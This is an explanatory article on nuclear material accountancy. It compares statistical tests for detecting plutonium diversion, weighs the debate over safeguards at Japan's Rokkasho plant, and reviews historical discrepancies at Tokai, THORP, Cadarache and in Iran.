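GEMUF does not require a guess about the loss pattern, but it also responds to patterns that no diverter would produce, which makes it less likely to detect a real diversion. This effect grows with the number of balances. At the reference plant with twelve monthly balances, the threshold is 21.0, and GEMUF has about a 23% chance of detecting 8 kg spread evenly over the year, compared with 70% for a test on the year's total MUF.

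The test's inventor, Seifert, also proposed a smoothed version. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *GEMUF*, this version estimates the loss in each period as a weighted average of five balances, with a weight of 3/7 for the middle one and 1/7 for each of the others. The averaging reduces scatter but introduces bias, and the estimate for any period cannot be calculated until two more balances are available.

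Sandia National Laboratories also warn that GEMUF is very sensitive to a wrong covariance matrix. Its false alarm probability rises from 5% to about 15% if the June stocktaking has a variance of 9 kg² instead of 4 kg², and to about 22% if the analyst overlooks the receiving scale's shared error. For the test on the sum, the probability stays at 5% in the first case and rises to 17% in the second. SITMUF depends on the same matrix. Avenhaus and colleagues note that calculating the transformed values requires knowing the matrix exactly, and they leave open how well the tests withstand errors in it.

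### Setting a threshold by simulation

Few of these tests have a simple formula for the threshold over a fixed number of balances, so analysts usually find it by simulation. They simulate many years of balances with no loss, run the test on each year, and record each year's highest score. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed. To find the detection probability for a particular loss, they add that loss to the simulated data and count how often the score passes the threshold.

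In Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, users of the MAPIT program apply Page's test to SITMUF from a simulated uranium plant. The plant operates 270 days a year and closes a balance about every 17 days, and all random and systematic errors are 0.5%. With k = 0.5, a threshold near 0.5 gives false alarms in 5% of the simulated years, and the test then detects an abrupt loss in 50–60% of the years. That detection rate applies only to the particular loss in the data set.

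A threshold of 0.5 is surprisingly low. If the SITMUF values had a standard deviation of one, about 16% of them would exceed 1.0, and a single such value would push the score from zero past 0.5. More than 90% of years would then have a false alarm. The values in the exercise must therefore vary much less than they should, which means the calculated covariance matrix overstates the errors. One likely reason is MAPIT's practice, described earlier, of applying the random error to a whole period's total. Setting the threshold by simulation compensates for the overstatement. An inspector who took h from a textbook table would have almost no false alarms but would also miss most losses.

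The number of simulated years also affects how accurately the false alarm probability can be estimated. The exercise suggests 50 years, and 5% of 50 is two or three, so the real probability could easily be 2% or 8%. With 300 simulated years, which Sandia National Laboratories used for its own plots, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 3 to 1.3 percentage points.

The program code printed in the manual also differs from the formula for Page's test. It adds the previous SITMUF value instead of the previous score, so it would combine only two balances at a time. On the eight values above, its result would never exceed 2.1, so it would not raise an alarm.

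### How the tests compare over a long series

In one of the most detailed comparisons, Avenhaus and colleagues simulated a reprocessing plant that handles ten tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. Each balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. The series lasts 60 balances, or a year and a half of operation, and nobody recalibrates the instruments. Each test has a 5% false alarm probability over the whole series.

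The table gives some of the results. The first column of percentages is the chance of detection for an inspector who knows the pattern of the loss in advance, and no other test can have a higher chance. Page's test on the transformed values is two-sided here, so it also gives an alarm for a run of unusually low values.

| Loss | Pattern known | Repeated CUMUF | Page's test on MUF | Each transformed value | Page's test on transformed values |
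| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kg over balances 1–40 | 99.9% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 39.0% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg over balances 11–50 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 95.7% |
| 50 kg over balances 10–15 and 35–40 | 99.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg in every fifth balance, 11–46 | 99.9% | 6.4% | 9.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| 50 kg over all 60, worst-case pattern | 9.3% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
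| 500 kg over all 60, worst-case pattern | 94.5% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 21.9% | 26.4% |

Page's test on the transformed values detects a loss of 50 kg almost every time if the loss lasts for 40 of the 60 balances. If the diverter spreads the same 50 kg over all 60, the chance of an alarm is about the same as when nothing is missing. Even a loss of 500 kg usually goes undetected when it is spread over all 60.

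The difference comes from the systematic errors, which in this plant have a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg per balance and stay the same throughout the series. A steady loss of 0.8 kg per balance looks like a small calibration error. After a few balances, the transformation predicts that the next one will also be about 0.8 kg too high and subtracts that amount. If the loss starts only after ten balances, the calibration error can already be estimated from those ten, and the extra 1.25 kg per balance stands out.

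CUMUF does not subtract the steady part, so it can detect a large steady loss. But over 60 balances its standard deviation is 154 kg, too large to detect a loss of 50 kg reliably. Recalibration would help much more than a different test. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that if staff recalibrated after every balance, and the systematic errors of the inventory measurements were negligible, the standard deviation would fall to 20.8 kg. A test on the sum would then detect the 50 kg loss about 78% of the time.

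A test that is likely to detect a loss may still detect it late. When the loss lasts from balance 1 to balance 40, Page's test detects it 99.8% of the time, but the alarm comes on average at about balance 50, because the test responds to the drop when the diversion ends. By then the plutonium is gone. For a loss that begins at balance 21 and continues to the end, the alarm comes on average about ten balances after the loss begins. For losses concentrated in two blocks of six balances, the tests on transformed values give an alarm two to five balances after the first block begins.

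Smaller losses are harder to detect, even with a favourable pattern. Page's test on the transformed values detects 55% of 30 kg losses over balances 11–50 and 89% of those over balances 21–60. Avenhaus and colleagues also tried a "power one" test, which adds up the standardised transformed values and raises the threshold as the series grows. It is certain to detect a constant loss eventually, but after 60 balances it had detected a 500 kg loss in the worst-case pattern only about half the time.

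They conclude that no test is best for every pattern of loss, and recommend using one test on the cumulative sum of MUF and one on the transformed values. The two tests must share the total false alarm probability. If each gets 2.5%, a single test on the final sum detects the worst-case loss of 500 kg about 90% of the time, compared with 94.5% if it had the full 5%. This small reduction is worth accepting to also detect losses that start partway through the sequence. They advise against running all the tests at once, because that would leave the false alarm rate uncontrolled.

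Other comparisons have used different criteria. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, judged Page's test, a modified version of it and the sequential probability ratio test by their expected time to detection and their chance of detecting an abrupt loss. The sequential probability ratio test adds up evidence until the total reaches either an upper limit, where it declares a loss, or a lower limit, where it declares no loss. Page's test in effect restarts this test each time the total reaches the lower limit. *Statistical Methods Detecting Loss Materials Using NRTA Data* (1995) compared eight sequential tests on data expected from Japan's planned Rokkasho reprocessing plant. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* compared tests for protracted losses at an industrial-scale plant. It discussed how to choose a best test but did not recommend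 one.

Page's test has become a common choice in practice. In *Incorporation of Page’s Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014) added it to Sandia's simulation of a reprocessing plant and called it effective against both abrupt and protracted losses. The results for the 60-balance series support that claim for protracted losses that begin after a period without loss, but not for a steady loss present from the start.

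### Process data and learned patterns

Operators also collect data to run the plant, such as readings from tanks and pipes. These readings are more frequent than material balances, but many measure plutonium or uranium only indirectly. To use them, an analyst compares each reading with its expected value and tests the differences, called residuals. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015) discusses residuals for both process data and material balances, so that similar tests can be used on both.

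For process data, the expected value must come from past behaviour. Burr and Hamada note that this requires a training period before testing, and that data from this period could also be used to update the covariance matrix.

In *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016) tested for diversion without using material balances. They simulated an enrichment plant that sells low enriched uranium and sometimes also secretly makes a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium. The monitor observes only the time between shipments and the plant's average power consumption. A clustering algorithm sorts 1,000 shipments made without diversion into customer types. A version of Page's test then checks whether later shipments still fit those types.

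In the test data, the plant diverted a kilogram once every five shipments on average and raised its power consumption by about 1% to avoid long delays. Of the four methods compared, only the one that analysed time and power together detected the diversion within a reasonable time.

The method was trained without any examples of diversions, but it assumed that a diversion would slightly raise the average energy or power, and the simulated diversions did exactly that. The task was also easier than it looks, because the extra kilogram raised the energy used (time multiplied by power) by 0.19 units, when its normal scatter was 0.03. Each diversion was therefore more than six standard deviations from normal once the type of order was known.

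A real plant would be harder to monitor than the simulated one. Collecting 1,000 training shipments would take roughly 90 years at the simulated plant's average of about 33 days per shipment. A new customer who ordered a higher enrichment than the others would probably trigger an alarm. The method also needs a training period known to be free of diversion. If the plant had diverted a kilogram in one shipment out of five from the beginning, the algorithm would have learned to treat those shipments as normal, much as SITMUF absorbs a steady loss that began with the first balance.

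## Can accountancy detect the loss of one significant quantity at a large plant?

Accountancy alone cannot reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a large plant. At a plant that separates about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an annual balance has less than a one in ten chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Systematic errors would have to shrink about fourteenfold to raise that chance to 95%. Critics and designers of safeguards agree that accountancy alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether tank monitoring, frequent balances, cameras and seals make up for its limits.

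### The critics' figures

In 1990, Marvin Miller used as his example the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He argued that the IAEA's own detection goals were a fair test of its safeguards, partly because meeting them would also force plants to control their material well enough to deter thieves. He assumed one stocktaking a year and used the IAEA's figure for the error of a balance at a reprocessing plant, 1% of throughput. On these assumptions, the smallest loss that a balance could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. By the 3.29σ rule, this implies a σMUF of about 75 kg and a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

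Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, revisited the argument in his 2005 paper *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. He writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. This slightly overstates the problem, because an observed MUF of 123 kg would reach the alarm threshold.

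Miller named three developments that could change his conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, weekly balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman found little progress on the first, because the IAEA still gave the error as 1% in 2001. But that figure dates from the 1970s, so it is poor evidence of what instruments could do thirty years later. At the larger reference plant, where errors are close to today's target values, the smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect is 95 kg. That is twelve significant quantities instead of Miller's thirty, so his conclusion still holds. On weekly balances, Lyman objected that cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors would have to rely on less certain measurements of material still in process.

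Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) criticised the goals themselves in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. NRDC had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, or 1 kg for plutonium. The smaller reference plant would detect a loss of 1 kg only about 8% of the time, so by this standard even a one-tonne plant has the problem that Miller found at Rokkasho. Cochran also objected to the IAEA's goal of detecting a loss of separated plutonium within a month. A prepared state could make weapon components in less than a month, and diplomats would need more time than that to stop it. However, the IAEA's 1972 text also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and deterrence can work even if an alarm comes too late for diplomacy.

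Cochran put the inventory differences of reprocessing plants at 0.5–1% of throughput. He concluded that a state could take 8 kg without detection in about a month at a large plant, or in a year at a pilot plant. The table uses his inventory differences as σMUF, with a 5% false alarm probability.

| Plant | Plutonium a year | σMUF | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg in an annual balance |
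| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller's Rokkasho | 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 246 kg | 6% |
| Cochran's large plant | 8,000 kg | 40–80 kg | 132–263 kg | 6–7% |
| Cochran's pilot plant | 800 kg | 4–8 kg | 13–26 kg | 26–64% |
| Larger reference plant | 8,000 kg | 28.9 kg | 95 kg | 9% |

Cochran's conclusion holds for the large plant but is too strong for the pilot plant, where a diverter would face a substantial risk of an alarm.

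Lyman also suggested accepting more false alarms, as travellers do at airport security, but that would not help here. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability at the larger reference plant, inspectors would have to set the threshold so low that 91% of balances with no loss would also raise an alarm. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

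For some years the IAEA judged large plants by a standard it called the accountancy verification goal, which was based on what their measurements could realistically detect. Kuperman and colleagues complain that this lowered the goal until existing safeguards could meet it. According to Lyman, the IAEA seems to have dropped the standard by 1991.

### The reply: Rokkasho's other safeguards

The specialists who planned Rokkasho's safeguards started from the same premise as Miller. More than 50 of them, from five countries and two inspectorates, met between 1988 and 1992 in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). Johnson and Ehinger (2010) report in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that the forum expected measurements to be too insensitive to detect the diversion of one significant quantity in time. The IAEA therefore made process monitoring the "center piece" of its approach.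 Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), who worked at US national laboratories, agree in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* that accountancy alone cannot meet the objective at a large plant. They propose combining it with other measures, some of which they had helped to develop at Rokkasho.

| Measure at Rokkasho | What it adds | Known weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balances every seven to ten days | Earlier warning than a monthly or annual balance | The sampling system can draw from only a few tanks at once |
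| Solution monitoring in 92 tanks | A continuous record of solution volumes and transfers | It does not measure the concentration of plutonium |
| On-site laboratory for inspectors | Faster analysis and less opportunity to tamper with samples | Results were still hard to get in time in 2007 |
| About 70 cameras, plus seals | Evidence of whether anyone moved or opened something | Reviewing the images takes inspectors a lot of time |
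| Neutron monitors on waste | An estimate of plutonium in waste from its curium content | The ratio of plutonium to curium may not stay constant |

Inspectors also examined the plant during construction. They traced critical pipes, made three-dimensional laser scans of equipment, and checked the calibration of nearly 100 tanks. The pressure-measuring tubes in the input accountability tank had sheaths that trapped air bubbles and caused false readings. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. If the sheaths had stayed in place, they could have biased every measurement of incoming plutonium.

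The argument for combining these measures is that a diverter has to defeat all of them and keep the false records consistent. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, where inspectors copied the operator's chart recordings for 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies. The operator could have falsified the charts, but coordinating the changes across several recorders would have taken great effort. The argument is stronger at Rokkasho, which has more tanks under observation and some instruments that the operator does not control.

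Lyman objects that the system depends too much on the operator. Members of the team that developed it had called "open and full cooperation between all parties" the most important factor in its success. The system might fail if a state does not cooperate, which is the case that matters most for safeguards. Sharing equipment adds to the problem. Johnson and Ehinger acknowledge that most of the jointly used systems originally had little protection against false data, and that adding it later was expensive. The IAEA and Japan have run the on-site laboratory together since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes using the operator's own laboratory if the joint one is unavailable.

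Kuperman and colleagues accept that cameras and seals are useful, but argue that these devices cannot cover the many pipes, valves and pumps of a reprocessing plant. They also criticise the IAEA for relaxing inspections at declared plants in countries where it has found no sign of secret ones. A diverter would need a secret plant to turn the plutonium into a weapon, so the policy makes sense only if the IAEA would find that plant and the diverter could not send the material abroad.

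### How much of the reply is a probability?

With Miller's 1% error, the smallest loss that a 30-day balance could reliably detect is about 20 kg. This threshold falls below 8 kg only if the balance covers less than about twelve days, which is consistent with Rokkasho's move from monthly balances to one every seven to ten days.

This calculation ignores the error in measuring the plutonium still in the plant and the false alarms that come from testing 36 times a year. The next table includes both for the larger reference plant. It assumes that somebody takes 8 kg within one ten-day period and that inspectors test each balance separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

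| Error of one stocktaking | σMUF for ten days | Chance of detecting the 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 kg | 1.1 kg | over 99.9% |
| 1.1 kg | 1.8 kg | 95% |
| 2.1 kg | 3.1 kg | 35% |
| 3.7 kg | 5.2 kg | 7% |

The first row uses the reference plant's 50 kg inventory, which is small for a plant of this size. The last two rows use errors from the simulated ten-tonne plant described earlier. The first of these assumes no fluctuation in the plant's unmeasured stock, and the second assumes a 3 kg fluctuation. Testing several balances together would improve the results in the last two rows but would delay the alarm. The results would improve because later stocktakings measure the reduced stock again.

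Frequent balances can therefore detect an abrupt loss only if staff can measure the stock in a running plant to within about 1 kg. The operator of Rokkasho built a scale model of some of the equipment to estimate how much material it holds. Ehinger and Johnson recall that a major problem with near-real-time accountancy at Japan's older plant at Tokai was the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the probability of detection. If the diverter spreads the 8 kg over the year, the guaranteed chance of detection remains 9% however often staff close the balance.

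For solution monitoring, the probability of detection depends on how the diverter removes the plutonium. In the input batch worked out earlier, 2,500 litres of solution contain 5 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is in about 4,000 litres. Draining that much at once would leave an obvious gap in the tank records. Taking 2.5 litres from each of the year's 1,600 batches would also yield 8 kg, but 2.5 litres is 0.1% of a batch, the same as the target systematic error for measuring the volume of a full tank. Later in the process the solution is more concentrated, and at 200 g of plutonium per litre, 8 kg would fit in 40 litres.

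An analyst can calculate a detection probability for each of these scenarios, but not a single probability that covers every scenario. The contribution of cameras and seals is harder to quantify, because it depends on whether the diverter's route passes them and whether an inspector recognises what the images show. Johnson and Ehinger say the combined system is meant to add assurance that the plant operates as declared, but they give no detection probability for it. Lyman wrote in 2005 that he had seen no claim in any report that Rokkasho could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

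If an annual balance misses a slow loss of 8 kg 91% of the time, the other measures must detect it 94.5% of the time to bring the total to 95%, so accountancy contributes almost nothing against that kind of loss. Three independent measures that each detected it 60% of the time would together reach 94%. But if all three relied on the same instrument, a diverter could defeat them all by falsifying its signal. Protecting shared instruments and laboratories against tampering therefore matters as much as the number of measures.

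The critics are right that this is a weaker kind of assurance than a stated detection probability, but a diverter's total risk of being caught is higher than the 6% or 9%, as the defenders say. No probability has been published for the combined system, so the dispute is about how independent its parts are.

### Could better measurement close the gap?

To detect an 8 kg loss 95% of the time with 5% false alarms, σMUF must be no more than 2.43 kg, which is a variance of 5.9 kg². At a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, the random errors of the larger reference plant contribute 1.9 kg². The systematic errors of receipts and shipments can therefore contribute no more than 4.1 kg² together. This is a standard deviation of 2.0 kg, or 0.025% of throughput, compared with 0.36% now.

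If both errors shrank in proportion, the systematic error would fall from 0.3% to 0.021% for receipts and from 0.2% to 0.014% for shipments. Here is how the figure for receipts compares with the international target values:

| Measurement | Systematic error | Effect on 8,000 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for the whole input measurement | 0.021% | 1.7 kg |
| Target for weighing on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 1.6 kg |
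| Target for volume in a new accountability tank | 0.1% | 8 kg |
| Target for isotope dilution in a hot cell | 0.2% | 16 kg |
| All input targets combined | 0.30% | 24 kg |

To detect the loss of one significant quantity, a large plant would have to measure the plutonium in dissolved spent fuel with about as little systematic error as in weighing a can. Even if sampling and chemical analysis were perfect, the error in measuring the solution's volume would be more than three times the permitted σMUF.

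Recalibration could achieve the same reduction only if staff replaced the whole systematic error of both measurements about 205 times a year. If half the systematic variance persisted through every calibration, σMUF would never fall below 20 kg. With NRDC's smaller significant quantity of 1 kg, σMUF would have to be 0.3 kg, and the weighing error alone would be too large.

### Rokkasho's status

These safeguards have not yet been tested in commercial operation at Rokkasho. The plant began processing spent fuel in 2006, after trials with chemicals and natural uranium, but its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has repeatedly postponed completion. In August 2024 the company moved the date to the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024). The company had expected Japan's nuclear regulator to approve the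 detailed design by March 2026, but the review was still going on in May 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the company's provisional plan of January 2026. The plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and output would reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites an industry figure of 6.6 tonnes a year at full design capacity. The table applies the reference plant's measurement errors and inventory to these amounts.

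| Stage | Plutonium in the balance | σMUF | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half-year | 600 kg | 2.3 kg | 97% |
| Fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 11.6 kg | 17% |
| Full capacity | 6,600 kg | 23.8 kg | 10% |

Good results in the first months would therefore be weak evidence of how well accountancy will work at full capacity. The 97% figure is also optimistic, because a new plant is still accumulating hold-up.

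### New kinds of plant

Some proposed plants are larger than Rokkasho. Durst and colleagues considered a US concept that would reprocess 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If each tonne contained 8 kg of plutonium, as in Rokkasho's plan, the plant would process 24 tonnes of plutonium a year. With the reference plant's errors, σMUF would be 87 kg, and the smallest loss that an annual balance could reliably detect would be 285 kg.

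Pyroprocessing, which separates spent fuel in molten salt or metal instead of acid, poses a different problem. In the small plant that Durst and colleagues examined, about 30 kg of plutonium would remain in the equipment, where inspectors could not measure it directly. If this amount stayed constant, it would cancel out of the material balance. If staff had to estimate it independently at each stocktaking, a 10% error in each estimate would give a σMUF of 4.2 kg before counting any other errors. Detecting a loss of 8 kg reliably would require the error in each estimate to be below 5.7%, however little fuel the plant processed.

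Durst and colleagues compared four ways to account for the plutonium. Some rely on counting neutrons, most of which come from curium, and multiplying by an assumed ratio of plutonium to curium. An error in that ratio is systematic, so a 2% error would make a 300 kg balance wrong by 6 kg. The most accurate option would first melt the chopped fuel into a uniform salt that staff could sample, but this would require redesigning the process. Durst and colleagues judged that conventional accountancy could work at a small plant if the analysis became accurate enough. *The Concept of Goals-Driven Safeguards* (Wigeland, Bjornard and Castle, 2009) proposes safeguards that use the inherent characteristics of each new process instead of applying rules written for older plants.

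Molten-salt reactors with liquid fuel would require bulk accountancy at the power station, because they have no fuel assemblies to count. The reactor also creates and consumes plutonium, so the book inventory depends on a calculation. Suppose that the salt holds 500 kg of plutonium and that staff can measure it to 1% at each stocktaking, with independent errors. σMUF would be at least 7.1 kg, and the smallest loss detected 95% of the time would be 23 kg. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require a measurement error of 0.34% or less.

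In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel consists of many thousands of balls, which staff can count even if the balls have no serial numbers. If each fresh ball held 7 g of uranium enriched to 15.5%, about 69,000 balls would contain a significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235. Occasional counting mistakes would matter little in comparison, but inspectors would still have to check that the balls contained the declared fuel.

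## What happened at plants that could not account for their material?

Most of the missing material was still on site, in places where nobody had measured it. At three plants in Japan and Britain, investigators traced most of the plutonium to process equipment, waste tanks or the floor of a sealed cell. In Iran, the IAEA concluded that a laboratory had made uranium metal without declaring it. Random measurement error was not the main cause in any of these cases.

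| Case | Difference | Did the accounts give the alarm? | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, Japan | About 69 kg of plutonium | Staff already knew that powder was building up | Hold-up, a bias outside the error model |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg of plutonium | Yes, but the explanation took decades | Unmeasured plutonium in waste, and decay |
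| THORP, Britain | About 160 kg of plutonium | Yes, months late | A real loss from the process through a broken pipe |
| Conversion plant and laboratory, Iran | A shortfall of natural uranium | Yes, when inspectors measured it | Undeclared work with uranium metal |

A list of known incidents cannot include losses that nobody noticed, so these cases don't show how often theft or diversion succeeds.

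### Hold-up at two fuel plants

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai-mura began making mixed oxide fuel in 1988. Staff soon noticed that unusual amounts of powder were sticking inside the glove boxes. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, according to Lyman's 2005 paper, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, although the paper gives no throughput for the plant. If the error met the IAEA's standard for plutonium fuel plants, 0.5% of throughput, 69 kg would be statistically significant unless the plant had processed more than eight tonnes of plutonium in those six years. The reprocessing plant in the same village handled less than seven tonnes in its first 25 years.

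The dispute was about whether hold-up explained all of the 69 kg. The operator, a state corporation called PNC, had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to build a system that measured the powder without opening the glove boxes. The system's overall uncertainty was about 15%. If that was one standard deviation, it equaled about 10 kg, and even a reading of exactly 69 kg would have been consistent with a loss of up to 17 kg at 95% confidence. Excluding a loss of 8 kg would have required an uncertainty of 7% or less.

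The IAEA therefore asked PNC to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made the dispute public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant down, cleaned out the old glove boxes and installed new ones, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the difference was below 10 kg.

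Whether that settled the matter depends on what the remaining 10 kg was. *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Lyman, 1998) describes both the original 70 kg and the remaining 10 kg as hold-up, but Lyman's later paper calls them MUF. If staff could measure 10 kg of hold-up to within 15%, the uncertainty would be only 1.5 kg. But 10 kg of MUF would be an unexplained difference larger than one significant quantity. Most of the public figures on this case come from Lyman, who worked for the institute that had publicised it.

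According to press reports, the site held another 100–150 kg of plutonium in scrap, which cleaning the glove boxes did not help to account for. Much of the scrap was too impure for accurate neutron counting, and measurement errors were 10–50%. Even with a 10% error, the standard deviation for 150 kg would be 15 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 49 kg. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could sample it. Kuperman and colleagues found almost no public information about the outcome.

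In 2002 Euratom, the European inspectorate, reported an "unacceptable amount" of MUF at a fuel plant at Cadarache in France, which operated from 1961 to 2004. About two years later it accepted the operator's explanation that the MUF came from differences between measurements and from poorly defined old materials. When the plant closed, the operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the glove boxes. By October 2009 the cleanup had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The French nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop.

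Kuperman and colleagues put the underestimate at almost five significant quantities, but the difference between 39 and 8 kg is 31 kg, which is slightly less than four significant quantities. Spread evenly over the plant's 43 years, this would be 0.7 kg a year. A test on the annual balance would be very unlikely to detect such a small bias, even at a plant as small as the reference plant.

### The Tokai reprocessing plant

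Reprocessing plants make their first accurate measurement of plutonium after dissolving the fuel. Before that, they rely on the reactor operator's estimate, a computer calculation of how much plutonium the fuel produced. The gap between the estimate and the measurement is the shipper–receiver difference. It is separate from MUF because the plant's balance begins with the measured amount.

At Tokai, a plant with an operating throughput of about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, this difference had reached 206 kg by September 2002, after 25 years of operation. That was about 3% of the plutonium processed. Japan's science ministry published the final explanation in April 2003, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003). A working group of the government, the IAEA and the operator had divided the 206 kg as follows:

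| Explanation | Plutonium | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residue that went to high-level waste without passing the input tank | 106 kg | Improved analysis of the waste |
| Radioactive decay before the fuel reached the input tank | 29 kg | Calculation for the years before 1994 |
| Plutonium left on pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg | A neutron monitor developed with Los Alamos |
| Unexplained | 59 kg | |

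The largest item came from the filters that clean the dissolved fuel. When staff washed these filters, undissolved residue went straight to the waste tanks. The tanks held 94 kg of plutonium, and another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns the waste into glass, for a total of 110 kg after rounding. The working group subtracted the 4 kg of this that had passed through the input tank.

A test on MUF would have missed the 106 kg because the material never entered the plant's books as a receipt. The comparison with the reactors' estimates revealed it. Johnson and Ehinger list shipper–receiver differences among the lessons from a 1987 IAEA improvement plan for Tokai, so specialists had known about the subject for years. MEXT acknowledged that correcting the records had taken too long.

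Lyman questioned how Japan could give such precise figures for plutonium in waste and on cladding, which are hard to measure. The objection is reasonable, because a 10% error in the 106 kg would be 11 kg, more than one significant quantity. MEXT considered the remaining 59 kg, or 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors, and the IAEA agreed. Both also relied on inspections, seals and cameras to conclude that there was no sign of diversion. The accounts alone could not have supported that conclusion, since 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

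### The leak at THORP

In April 2005, staff at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield found that a pipe had broken inside a heavily shielded cell. About 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* cites the British safety regulator's estimate that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium. An earlier estimate, quoted by Lyman, was 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium.

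*Culture clubbed*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the leak began before 28 August 2004 and worsened in January 2005, when the pipe broke completely. The plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper–receiver difference in March. The operator shut the plant down on 18 April and located the leak two days later. Nuclear Engineering International also reported the investigators' conclusion that staff might have recognised the problem months earlier if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures.

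The spilled volume was 3.5 times the capacity of the accountancy tank that the pipe fed, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. At the average concentration, a full tank would have held about 46 kg of plutonium, or nearly six significant quantities. Comparing the spill with the tank gives a better idea of its scale than comparing it with annual throughput, because it shows that staff could have missed the equivalent of three full batches.

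Accountancy gave a clear warning late, but still before the safety systems did. Several safety indicators were not working, and staff did not respond properly to other signs. A bulletin from the US Department of Energy describes a "new plant" culture at THORP that persisted despite earlier leaks. One of those leaks, in 1998, went unnoticed for years even though instruments and samples suggested a problem.

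Lyman considers the incident evidence against near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 Euratom and the plant's operator, BNFL, had said that the method was "fully operational" at THORP, but after the leak BNFL said that its accounts were not designed to track material in real time. The statements may be compatible, because the pipe broke just above the tank where staff made the first accurate measurement. A balance that started at that tank would not have included the lost solution, however often staff calculated it. Comparing the volume leaving one vessel with the volume arriving in the next would have been a better check. BNFL's review recommended tracking material to detect leaks and misdirected transfers promptly.

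How late the alarm came also depends on which detection goal is used. Lyman uses the one-month goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium. The plutonium at THORP was still mixed with uranium and highly radioactive waste, so the three-month goal for irradiated material may be fairer. The March warning came within three months of the complete break, but at least six months after the leak began.

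The plutonium had left the process but was still inside the building. Staff pumped the solution back into the plant's vessels in May 2005, and recovering the material confirmed the explanation.

### Iran's uranium conversion plant

In March 2022, inspectors at Iran's Uranium Conversion Facility verified the dissolving of natural uranium from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. The uranium had arrived as solid waste and pieces of metal, and Iran had declared its mass as 302.7 kg. The inspectors found less than that, and Iran confirmed the shortfall.

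The follow-up at the conversion plant took almost two years. Iran submitted revised accounts in April 2023, but the IAEA found they did not address the discrepancy. The agency explained its objections in a letter that September, received new information in November and planned further checks at the plant, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran supplied corrected accounts on 7 February 2024. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), issued later that month, calls the discrepancy "rectified".

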